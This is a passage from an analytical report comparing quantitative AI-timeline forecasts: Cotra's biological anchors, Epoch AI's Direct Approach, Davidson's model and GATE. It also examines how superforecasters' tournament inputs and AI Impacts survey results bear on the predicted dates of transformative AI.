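F is the computation the system performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra's central value for F is 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her estimate for the human brain. P is the number of parameters, which she derived from F using the ratio between the two in existing neural networks. H is the horizon in subjective seconds, and K × P^α is the number of horizons of data that training requires, with α at about 0.8. The short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium horizon up to 12 days and the long horizon up to 32 years. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

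She also ruled out requirements that developers had already met. DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP without being transformative, so she set the probability of any lower requirement to zero and reduced the probabilities between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and she accounted for this when choosing the weights.

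Three projections turn the requirements into dates. The first is for hardware prices, where a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and this amount doubles every 2.5 years until it levels off after roughly a millionfold improvement. The second is for spending on the largest training run, which is projected to be $1 billion in 2025 and to double every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which grows by 3% a year. Both are the same for every anchor. The third, for algorithmic progress, varies between anchors, as the table shows.

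The medium-horizon anchor's requirement falls from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to its minimum of 3 × 10³¹ FLOP by about 2040. By 2044 a dollar buys about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and 1% of GDP is about $400 billion, so the largest affordable training run is also about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. This anchor alone would therefore give a median of roughly 2044. The mixture's median is 2052 because the anchors with higher requirements and the "none of these" share push it later.

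### What later modellers copied and what they replaced

Davidson took the compute requirement from biological anchors but replaced its fixed trends for software and hardware progress. In Davidson's model, both improve with research spending, at diminishing returns. A companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, describes the framework as inspired by the one in biological anchors.

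Epoch AI did roughly the opposite in its Direct Approach, replacing the requirement and re-estimating the projections from newer data. The requirement comes from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training text, and E the error that no amount of training can remove. Epoch AI's staff gave an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for the length of text over which the model must pass for human. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. The staff also guessed that a human judge needs about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge.

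Because the result is an upper bound, Epoch AI reduced its distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, to five sevenths of the original. A bound of 10³⁵ FLOP became an estimate of about 10³² FLOP. Like Cotra, Epoch AI also lowered the probability of compute requirements that developers had already reached, but by then the largest training run was about 10²⁵ FLOP.

Matthew Barnett's compute-based essay for Epoch AI uses the same interactive model for the supply of compute. He sets the compute requirement by his own judgement, informed by the Direct Approach.

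*GATE* lets users set how much computation automation needs, but the paper credits Cotra and an earlier essay by Moravec with inspiring the way it links computation to the share of tasks that AI can do. Users can also set the returns to research, the limits on hardware efficiency, the cost of expanding production quickly, and how well AI can substitute for human labour. One optional extension makes investors uncertain about the computation requirement and lets them learn from results. In *Comments from Ryan*, a review written for Epoch AI, Greenblatt thought *GATE* was better than earlier models at showing how income from automation pays for new chip factories.

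The AI Futures Project uses measurements of current AI systems in place of the anchors. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts the Automated Coder and later milestones. The model estimates the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs by extrapolating the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans.

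| Model | Training requirement | Hardware price and spending | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's essay (Barnett) | Replaced with a personal estimate | Re-estimated from Epoch AI's trend data | Re-estimated from image-recognition data |
| Direct Approach | Replaced with a language-model scaling law | Re-estimated from data on chips and training costs | Re-estimated from image-recognition data and a staff poll |
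| Davidson | Copied from Cotra | Replaced with equations for research and investment | Replaced with an equation for software research |
| *GATE* | Replaced with a user setting; link to automation inspired by Cotra and Moravec | Replaced with a planner's investment choices | Replaced with an equation for software research |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Replaced with METR's time horizons | Replaced with the project's own compute forecasts | Replaced with a model of AI-assisted research |

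Re-estimating an input can matter as much as replacing one. According to Hadshar, the Direct Approach's original defaults gave a median of 2036. In October 2023 Epoch AI raised its estimate of annual spending growth from 34–91% to 146–246%, switching from the trend for the very largest training runs to the trend for all significant ones. In Cotra's model, spending grows by only 41% a year after 2025. Epoch also slightly raised its estimate of algorithmic progress. The Direct Approach's median is now 2029, with a 57% probability by 2030, and the higher spending growth probably explains most of the difference.

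### The history of one number

Cotra wrote, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The amount halved about every 16 months, a 44-fold fall in seven years that Davidson's base-rate model also uses. Cotra also considered an older study of six other areas of computing, where the halving times were between 13 and 36 months.

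Cotra then chose slower rates, with halving times of 24 to 42 months. Researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but nobody can yet measure how much compute training TAI takes, so any improvement has to come indirectly. TAI might also require separate advances in areas such as vision, language and motor control. She expected many readers to disagree with the adjustment, and some to think it should go in the opposite direction.

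In 2022 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a halving time of about nine months for image recognition, with wide uncertainty. Epoch AI adopted this estimate for the Direct Approach and multiplied the implied rate of progress by a factor for how well progress in vision carries over to TAI. The published specification's median for this factor is about two thirds, which lengthens the halving time to 14 months.

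Epoch AI's staff therefore suspected, as Cotra did, that image recognition overstates progress. A discount of the same size would have turned her 16 months into 24, the value she used for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors. For these anchors, nearly all of the difference from the Direct Approach comes from the newer measurement, not a different judgement about how well progress transfers.

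| Estimate | What it describes | Computation needed halves every |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image recognition | 16 months |
| Cotra, 2020 | TAI | 24–42 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image recognition | 9 months |
| Direct Approach, 2023 | TAI | About 14 months |
| Epoch AI's trend data, by 2025 | Leading AI models | 7–8 months |

The last row corresponds to training efficiency tripling every year. Training would become about 59,000 times more efficient over ten years, compared with 32 times at Cotra's fastest rate.

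Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, later research found that its apparent speed varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so researchers had already found most of the savings, but tasks at the frontier still had plenty of room for improvement. If that is right, Cotra's mistake was to assume that progress on a narrow benchmark would be faster than progress towards TAI.

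*GATE*, published in 2025, acknowledges a different problem with its own method. It treats algorithmic progress as one multiplier on computation, although an improvement may help more at some scales than at others. Suppose a new design halves the computation needed for a small training run but cuts it tenfold for a large one. Researchers would measure a twofold gain on small runs and a tenfold gain on large ones. Part of the tenfold gain therefore depends on having enough computation for a large run.

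This matters for forecasts because the models usually multiply the growth of software by the growth of computation. Barnett had already suggested in a 2023 essay for Epoch AI that hardware drives much of algorithmic progress, either because some algorithms work only at large scale or because testing new ones takes a lot of computation. If so, algorithmic progress will slow when spending reaches its ceiling, and a model in which software keeps improving at the old rate will put too much probability on the years just after spending slows.

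### Running Cotra's model again with other inputs

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher later at Apollo Research, kept the structure of biological anchors and changed its inputs. His best-guess median was 2036, 16 years earlier than Cotra's.

| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time from better algorithms | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years |
| Halving time of hardware prices | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
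| Computation per second, compared with the brain | 10 times | About a third |
| Weight on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors | 25% | 34% |
| Weight on the genome and evolution anchors | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 2052 | 2036 |

The third row has a larger effect than it appears to. In Cotra's formula, P rises in proportion to F, so the requirement for a horizon anchor is proportional to F to the power of 1.8. Lowering F by 1.5 orders of magnitude therefore lowers the requirement by 2.7 orders of magnitude, or about 500-fold. At the initial growth rate in Cotra's model, about 2.6-fold a year, that brings TAI forward by more than six years. No measurement settles this input, because it expresses how efficient a future AI system will be compared with a brain.

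Hobbhahn also published an aggressive version, with a median of 2032, and a more cautious personal forecast of 2041. By December 2023 his median was 2030 or earlier. Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, recalls that when Cotra's spreadsheet came out, he adjusted each parameter and got a median of around 2030. A critic objected that if plausible inputs can give either 2030 or 2050, forecasters may be choosing inputs that match their intuitions. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed those intuitions, although it was hard to be sure which had come first.

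In 2022, Cotra revised both the model's inputs and what it was estimating. She had imagined AI that could do nearly all the work of remote employees, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon be able to automate the rest. This needs a smaller model, and probably a shorter horizon too, since a coding model does not have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person. She also gave explicit weight to a requirement close to that of a scaled-up language model, with a horizon of about one second, compared with an average of about 32 seconds for her original short-horizon anchor. Her probability of TAI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%.

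Cotra may have overcorrected her 2020 figure for FLOP per dollar. She decided it was nearly ten times too low and left its growth rate unchanged, which alone brings the forecast forward by a little over two years. Epoch AI put the actual figure at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2023. Cotra's original projection for that year, 2.3 × 10¹⁷, is closer to this than her corrected one, about 2 × 10¹⁸. Epoch AI and Cotra may count usable computation differently, which would explain some of the gap.

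### Which projections failed

Astral Codex Ten compared Cotra's and Davidson's projections with data from 2020 to 2025 that John Crox had collected from Epoch for a review of Davidson's model. The projections were fairly close on spending and hardware prices. However, they left out the growing length of training runs and assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the measured rate was 200%. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold growth that Astral Codex Ten attributes to the two forecasts.

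The 30% fits Cotra's inputs, but Davidson reported that software was already doubling about once a year. The 3.6-fold growth is higher than the 2.4- to 2.6-fold that Cotra's main rates for 2025 onwards imply. With either figure, algorithmic progress accounts for more than half of her shortfall in orders of magnitude. Cotra's spending level for 2025 was about right. She expected a $1 billion training run, and Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released that year, cost about $400 million to train. However, her growth rate for spending after 2025 looks much too low.

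Astral Codex Ten concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have made the forecast very close. That is true only if the correction also removes Cotra's limits on total algorithmic improvement. At a threefold gain per year, algorithms would have reached her limit for the short-horizon anchor in 2024 and for the medium-horizon anchor in 2026. If the limits stay, a faster rate does not change the medium-horizon date of 2044 in the example above, because the compute requirement has already reached its minimum by then. The Direct Approach sets a looser limit, with a median of about five orders of magnitude.

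The training requirement has also fallen in updates of Davidson's model. Crox's recalculation with Epoch's numbers gives AGI in 2030. Another set of runs from 2025 tests the two main changes separately. Faster growth of effective compute alone moves full automation from about 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the training requirement alone, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, moves it to 2032. Both changes together move it to late 2028.

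The lower requirement is now based on what AI systems can do rather than on biology. It starts from the assumption that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, then adds Davidson's estimate of how much more effective compute full automation would take. The 2.5% is a guess within a plausible range of 1% to 10%. This estimate is uncertain, like the comparison with the brain that it replaces in these runs, but researchers can at least test it.

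### What the models share and what is new

All of these models use effective compute, which treats a better algorithm as equivalent to more computation. Several also rely on the same data. The estimates of algorithmic progress in Cotra, Barnett and the Direct Approach come from image-recognition results, and both the Direct Approach and the 2025 updates of Davidson's model use Epoch's trend data.

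Some of the same people and organizations also contributed to several of the models. Open Philanthropy published both Cotra's and Davidson's reports. Epoch AI coded Davidson's model and ran its simulations, as Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains. Kokotajlo wrote most of the description of the framework in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* and commented on the Direct Approach. Davidson credits the researcher Carl Shulman with many of his core ideas, and Cotra thanked Shulman for several of her 2022 revisions. Hobbhahn reran biological anchors and co-wrote the study of chip performance that the Direct Approach uses. Because of these connections, agreement between the models may not be fully independent evidence, although shared contributors are a less serious problem than shared numbers.

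The scaling law in the Direct Approach is the clearest new evidence about the training requirement, because it comes from experiments on language models. Such evidence can raise the requirement in Cotra's model while lowering it in the Direct Approach. The 2022 scaling results showed that developers had been training language models on too little data for their size. This raises Cotra's requirement because she sets the size of the system by comparison with the brain, and a system of that size needs more data than previously thought. The Direct Approach instead sets a level of performance, which takes less computation to reach when size and data are better balanced.

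Later models added feedback from automation and equations for economic growth, but neither provides new evidence about how much computation TAI needs. An error in Cotra's estimate of that requirement therefore also affects Davidson's 2023 forecast, though not the Direct Approach with its default settings. An error in Epoch's measurements of algorithmic progress would shift the forecasts of the Direct Approach and the updated versions of Davidson's model in the same direction.

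## Superforecasters' inputs run through the compute models

The compute models mostly take their inputs from Cotra or from Epoch's trend data. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) replaced some of those inputs with answers from people who had not built the models. The answers came from the XPT, a forecasting tournament FRI held from June to October 2022.

### Who took part and what they forecast

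The XPT had 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, whose record comes mainly from questions about politics and economics. The other 89 were experts, some in AI and others in biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. Over four months and four stages, participants refined their own forecasts, argued with teammates and wrote summaries of each team's reasons. FRI gave prizes for good summaries. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, so for long-run questions FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer.

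*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The superforecasters did move towards one another on a question about the date of "advanced AI". The spread of their answers shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' answers grew by 35%, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). The superforecasters' agreement is weak evidence that they were right, since reciprocal scoring rewards people for matching others.

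Three questions corresponded to inputs of the compute models: the cost of computation for the largest AI experiment, the price of computing, and the efficiency of training image classifiers on the ImageNet benchmark. FRI did not ask how much computation TAI would require, and that input stayed as the modeller had set it in both exercises below.

### The Direct Approach with new inputs

FRI and Rose Hadshar, a researcher who worked with the institute, first calculated growth rates from the answers. For spending, they took the forecasters' median 5th-percentile answers for 2024 and 2050 and worked out the annual growth between them, then did the same with the 95th-percentile answers. For algorithms they used 2024 and 2030. They left Epoch AI's other inputs alone. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives these results, with each output averaged over five runs of the model:

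| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Growth in spending a year | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| **TAI by 2050** | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| **TAI by 2100** | 80% | 66% | 74% |
| **Median** | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

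Spending growth had the largest effect on the date, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The starting cost hardly mattered. The two growth rates matter about equally because, in a rough calculation from the midpoints of the ranges, each leaves the superforecasters' effective compute nearly 40 times lower than Epoch AI's after a decade. Spending grows about 84-fold over that time at Epoch AI's midpoint and 2.2-fold at the superforecasters'. Better algorithms add a factor of about 290 with Epoch AI's inputs and eight with the superforecasters', after the model's discount of about a third for progress that does not carry over from vision to TAI.

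The exercise probably made the superforecasters look more pessimistic about algorithms than they were. Their median answers imply that the computation needed for a given ImageNet result halves every 1.6 years. The midpoint of the range in the table implies a halving time of a little over two years, because the range comes from their extreme answers.

The constant growth rate also distorts the path of spending. The superforecasters' medians were $35 million for 2024 and about $100 million for 2030, or 19% growth a year, and they expected growth to slow sharply after that. Applying one average rate from the start gives only $57 million in 2030.

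Many forecasters expected so little growth because they applied a modest multiplier to the cost of current training runs, while those with higher forecasts asked what large companies or governments could afford. Some teams thought training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, and pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google. One argued that a shortage of text would keep models small, so GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla. Another suggested that recent spending might have been "just researchers showing off", a remark Hadshar quotes in a note to the exercise.

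Epoch AI's estimates of algorithmic progress, spending growth and GPT-4's cost all came out after the tournament closed. Some of the 29-year difference between the two medians therefore reflects Epoch AI's newer evidence rather than a disagreement about the same evidence.

### The same answers in biological anchors

A companion exercise put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compares the inputs and the results:

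| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Computation needed halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| **Computation for TAI affordable by 2050** | 46% | 20% |
| **Affordable by 2100** | 78% | 60% |
| **Median** | About 2050 | About 2090 |

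Hadshar's general post on the tournament gives the last median as about 2080, but the model's probabilities of 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100 fit a median of 2090 better.

Spending growth was again the most important input. If spending doubles every 8.4 years, as the superforecasters' inputs imply, the largest training run goes from $35 million in 2024 to only about $300 million in 2050. By then, spending in Cotra's projection has reached its ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP, or several hundred billion dollars. The training run affordable under the superforecasters' inputs is therefore more than a thousand times smaller, before counting any difference in hardware prices.

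The superforecasters' ImageNet answers imply slower algorithmic progress than Epoch AI assumed but faster progress than Cotra assumed, so they move the two models in opposite directions. Cotra had deliberately discounted progress on narrow benchmarks, so the raw ImageNet figure was not directly comparable to hers. To check whether this mattered, Hadshar lengthened the forecasters' halving time by 70%, an estimate of Cotra's discount, and found no significant change in the outputs. This is plausible because Cotra's model also caps total algorithmic improvement, and most anchors would reach that cap within a few decades with either halving time.

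Even the most optimistic version of the superforecasters' inputs, which combined their 5th-percentile answers for hardware prices with their 95th-percentile answers for spending and algorithms, gave a median of about 2065. The most pessimistic version gave only a 31% probability by 2100. Both results depend on Cotra's distribution over compute requirements. In a discussion of Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* (2023), a commenter argued that the requirement mattered far more than any of the forecasters' inputs. With Cotra's other inputs unchanged, the commenter's preferred requirement gave a median of about 2030. Hadshar agreed that the requirement was more important, but replied that the forecasters' inputs would still move the median by about 40 years for someone who accepted Cotra's distribution.

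### Why the stated probabilities were so much lower

In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%, and the experts' was 16%. The Direct Approach gave 53% with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts', about 49 percentage points higher in each case.

Part of the explanation is the milestone. The survey counted TAI as any scenario in which world output in one year exceeds 115% of its previous yearly peak. The Direct Approach forecasts when AI will reach human-level performance on a transformative task. Someone could expect such AI by 2070 but doubt that regulation, slow adoption and physical bottlenecks would allow the economy to grow by 15% in a year. The same survey also asked about AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The tournament itself had asked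 whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2050 and by 2100. A straight line between those two answers gives a rough figure for 2070:

| Forecast for 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach with the group's inputs | 53% | 65% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI, interpolated | About 42% | About 61% |
| AGI, stated in the survey | 13% | 25% |
| TAI, stated in the survey | 3.75% | 16% |

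Asking about AGI instead of TAI closes only nine points of the 49-point gap for each group. The answers about Bostrom are much closer to the model, and the experts' answers nearly match it, though at most 15 experts answered. The superforecasters also gave a median of 2060 for "advanced AI", a single system that passes a two-hour Turing test, answers questions in many fields, solves interview-level coding problems and quickly learns an Atari game. This may be a lower bar than AGI.

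These figures make the 3.75% look less like a firm rejection of the model. The superforecasters' probability of AGI seems to fall from about 42% in the tournament to 13% in the survey, a larger drop than the one from the model's 53% to 42%. The two AGI questions differ, however, and requiring Bostrom's agreement could make the first harder or easier to satisfy than full substitution for human labour. The conditions also differed, as participants answered the survey alone and without incentives, between November 2022 and February 2023.

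The respondents also differed, since only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the questions behind the biological anchors inputs, and about as many answered the one about Bostrom, while 78 answered the survey. FRI recalculated the models' outputs using only tournament forecasts from people who later took the survey, and the outputs barely changed. It did not separately report the survey answers of the people who had supplied the inputs. If forecasters who chose the AI questions were more optimistic about AI, some of the apparent conflict is between different people.

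The survey answers were also inconsistent. The superforecasters' median probability that world output would ever grow by more than 15% in a year was 3.75% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100. The experts' median fell from 16% to 10%. The medians could fall only if some respondents gave the later date a lower probability than the earlier one. About 26% of superforecasters put AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years. The survey figures are therefore rough, but these inconsistencies are much smaller than the gap between the survey and the model.

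The remaining explanation is that forecasters reject the model itself. FRI thought this very likely, based on comments during the tournament, where some teams argued that scaling laws might fail and that AGI would need new breakthroughs. Suppose TAI has a 53% chance of arriving by 2070 if the Direct Approach is right and no chance otherwise. A superforecaster whose overall forecast is 3.75% must then give the model only a 7% chance of being right, because 0.07 × 53% ≈ 3.75%. For experts, the figure is 25%. Any chance of TAI by another route would lower both figures. Using the survey's AGI question instead of its TAI question raises them to 25% for superforecasters and 38% for experts, which seems a more believable degree of doubt about a new model.

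I think the milestone and the doubts about the model probably explain more of the gap than the inconsistencies do. Nobody can separate them properly, because FRI did not ask participants how likely TAI would be if the model's assumptions were true.

The 53% would not answer that question either. Another commenter on Hadshar's post pointed out that forecasters who accepted a low compute requirement would probably also forecast higher spending. Companies spend more on training when they expect AI to be worth more. The superforecasters presumably forecast spending for a future in which AI remains fairly modest, while the Direct Approach describes one in which more computation leads to TAI, so using their forecasts in the model mixes two incompatible views of the future. If the superforecasters had assumed the model was right, they would probably have raised their spending forecasts, and the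 model would have produced more than 53%.

### What training runs have cost since

The superforecasters' spending forecast was too low even before the tournament closed. GPT-4 cost an estimated $43–50 million to train in 2022, already more than the $35 million they forecast for 2024. They could not have known this, because OpenAI had not released the model and its cost was unclear. But their forecasts for later years were far too low as well. Their median for the most expensive run of 2030 was about $100 million, and their median 95th-percentile answer was $250 million, according to a correction in the discussion of Hadshar's post. An early year of the Metaculus question *What will the most expensive AI training run be* resolved at $178 million. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 is $400 million, more than the $300 million that the superforecasters' medians imply for 2050.

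The experts did little better, although some of them worked on AI. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in 2023 that both groups' forecasts for 2030 were between about $100 million and $180 million. If GPT-4.5 was the most expensive run of 2025, Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for that year was 2.5 times too high, while the superforecasters' path implied about $42 million, which was nearly ten times too low. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. That figure includes more than the cost of computing for one training run, but it is over a thousand times the superforecasters' median.

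Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the same forecasters also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Their error on spending matters more here because the dates of 2065 and 2090 depend directly on the spending forecasts. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the cost of OpenAI's largest known training runs roughly doubled each year, whereas the superforecasters expected a doubling every 8.4 years. Epoch AI's original range was also too low. Hadshar decided to "basically ignore" the tournament's forecasts of spending growth and used personal best guesses instead. These were closer to Cotra's for spending and hardware, and assumed faster algorithmic progress. With them, the biological anchors model gave a probability of about 53% by 2050, slightly higher than with Cotra's original inputs.

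Without the spending forecast, the case for a date as late as 2065 depends mainly on the superforecasters' answers about ImageNet. Those answers covered only one kind of image classifier and only the years to 2030, but the exercise applied them to TAI for the rest of the century. Epoch later estimated that training efficiency triples every year. That is a gain of almost 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, more than twice the top of the superforecasters' range.

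## How the compute models compare with surveys of machine-learning researchers

Only a few dozen people answered each of the XPT questions that supplied inputs for the compute models. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed far more people about timelines. Since 2016, it has run four rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which it sends to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. The survey includes questions about the dates of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns every occupation.

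| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 100 years away |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The calendar dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves. The 100-year figure is the median of the individual answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The same median for 2023 is 70 years, so on this measure the forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved from about 2116 to 2093. The survey response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023.

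AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with the phrase "sooner than we thought" in the subtitle.

### The gap depends on the question

The 2023 survey appeared at about the same time as two of the main compute models:

| Compute model | Median | Compared with HLMI (2047) | Compared with FAOL (2116) |
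|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach, revised | 2029 | 18 years earlier | 87 years earlier |
| Direct Approach, original | 2036 | 11 years earlier | 80 years earlier |
| Davidson | 2043 | 4 years earlier | 73 years earlier |
| Biological anchors | 2052 | 5 years later | 64 years earlier |

All the models give dates much earlier than the survey's FAOL date. Their dates are far closer to the HLMI date, with biological anchors later than it and the other models earlier. In 2022, the researchers' HLMI date was 2060, eight years later than the biological anchors date. The order has since reversed only because the researchers' date moved earlier; the biological anchors forecast, from Cotra's 2020 report, did not change.

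The usual picture of cautious researchers and bold modellers fits the early part of the curve even less well, because the surveyed researchers gave higher probabilities there than biological anchors does. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and about 20% by 2031, while biological anchors gives TAI an 8% chance by 2030. HLMI is also a demanding milestone because it includes physical work, which Davidson's "virtually all cognitive tasks" leaves out.

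Works that report a forecast from the survey usually give only the HLMI date. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported a forecast for either milestone. Six gave only HLMI, and one gave both. A reader who knows the survey from such citations will therefore think researchers and compute models roughly agree.

### How the wording moves the dates

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore arrive at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or earlier. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, however, researchers predicted that FAOL would arrive more than 60 years after HLMI.

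Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differ, but they list some differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast the automation of four specific jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name an occupation that they expect to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have imagined employers actually replacing everyone, although both definitions concern only feasibility.

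The occupations that respondents named do not fit well with another possible explanation, that the word "occupations" brings physical work to mind. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), so many AI researchers apparently expected jobs like their own to be among the last to be automated.

The second wording effect concerns the form of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone reaches a 10%, 50% and 90% probability. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within a set number of years. The median answers in 2023 were:

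| Milestone | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

The researchers who gave dates expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in half the time that the rest of the sample did. Averaging fitted curves instead of taking median answers gives much the same ratio, with 17 years (2040) for those who gave dates and 34 years (2057) for the rest. Davidson's 2043 and biological anchors' 2052 are both later than the first group's date and earlier than the second's.

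The effect also appears for single occupations. Among people who gave probabilities, the median answer was a 50% chance that machines can do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. Among those who gave dates, about 85% expected a 50% chance by 2043 or earlier. AI Impacts does not know which kind of answer is more accurate and gives the two equal weight.

### One curve from both questions

Adamczewski argued that HLMI and FAOL are two framings of one question and that the survey should have a single headline result. He pooled the answers to both, resampling the smaller FAOL group to give the two questions equal weight. For each year he then took the median of the respondents' probabilities, whereas AI Impacts had taken the mean.

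| Method | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His recalculated FAOL median is 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116. Oddly, the combined curve in the table reaches 80% before either of the separate ones. If the respondents' curves are combined by taking the mean, a minority who think full automation is centuries away can keep the result below 80% for a very long time. The median passes 80% as soon as half of the curves do, however low the others are.

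The choice between mean and median affects the 50% date much less than it affects the tails. By interpolation between the table's figures, an equal-weight mean of both questions would reach 50% in the late 2070s, a few years after Adamczewski's 2073. But it would reach 20% in the mid-2030s and only about 65% by 2110. His 2073 date therefore comes mainly from combining the questions, while the narrow spread around it comes from taking the median. Adamczewski was moderately confident that combining the questions was an improvement but had very low confidence in the median, which he chose for convenience.

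Adamczewski also used flexible curves that match each respondent's three answers exactly, in place of the gamma curves that AI Impacts had fitted. The gamma curves often miss some of the answers. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. These errors hardly affected the combined result, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

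Respondents disagree much more than the curve suggests. The middle half of them gave probabilities between 1% and 60% that full automation would be feasible by 2048, and between 25% and 100% that it would be by 2103. Adamczewski therefore advised against quoting the median year alone. His shortest recommended summary is that AI experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

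Biological anchors initially gives much higher probabilities than the combined survey curve. It gives 18% by 2036 and 47% by 2050, when the survey curve has only just passed 20%. By 2100 the two are almost the same, with biological anchors at 78% and the survey curve close to 80%.

### Why the geometric mean of odds failed

Some forecasters would have preferred the geometric mean of odds to both the mean and the median, but it doesn't work on these data because many of the probabilities are exactly 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the pooled probability 0%, a single 100% makes it 100%, and the result is undefined if both occur in the same year.

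Pooling forecasts by the geometric mean of their odds fails abruptly when one forecast is exactly 0%. If 99 people give a 50% chance and one gives a chance of one in a billion billion, the pooled forecast is about 40%. If that one person answers 0% instead, the pooled forecast falls to 0%.

Some of the zeros and ones come from the fitted curves, and computer arithmetic makes the problem worse. A computer can store a number extremely close to zero, but it rounds a number equally close to one up to exactly one, which unfairly favors high probabilities. More careful arithmetic would fix the rounding, but not the answers of respondents who entered 0% or 100% themselves. At least half of those who gave a probability of FAOL within ten years answered 0%.

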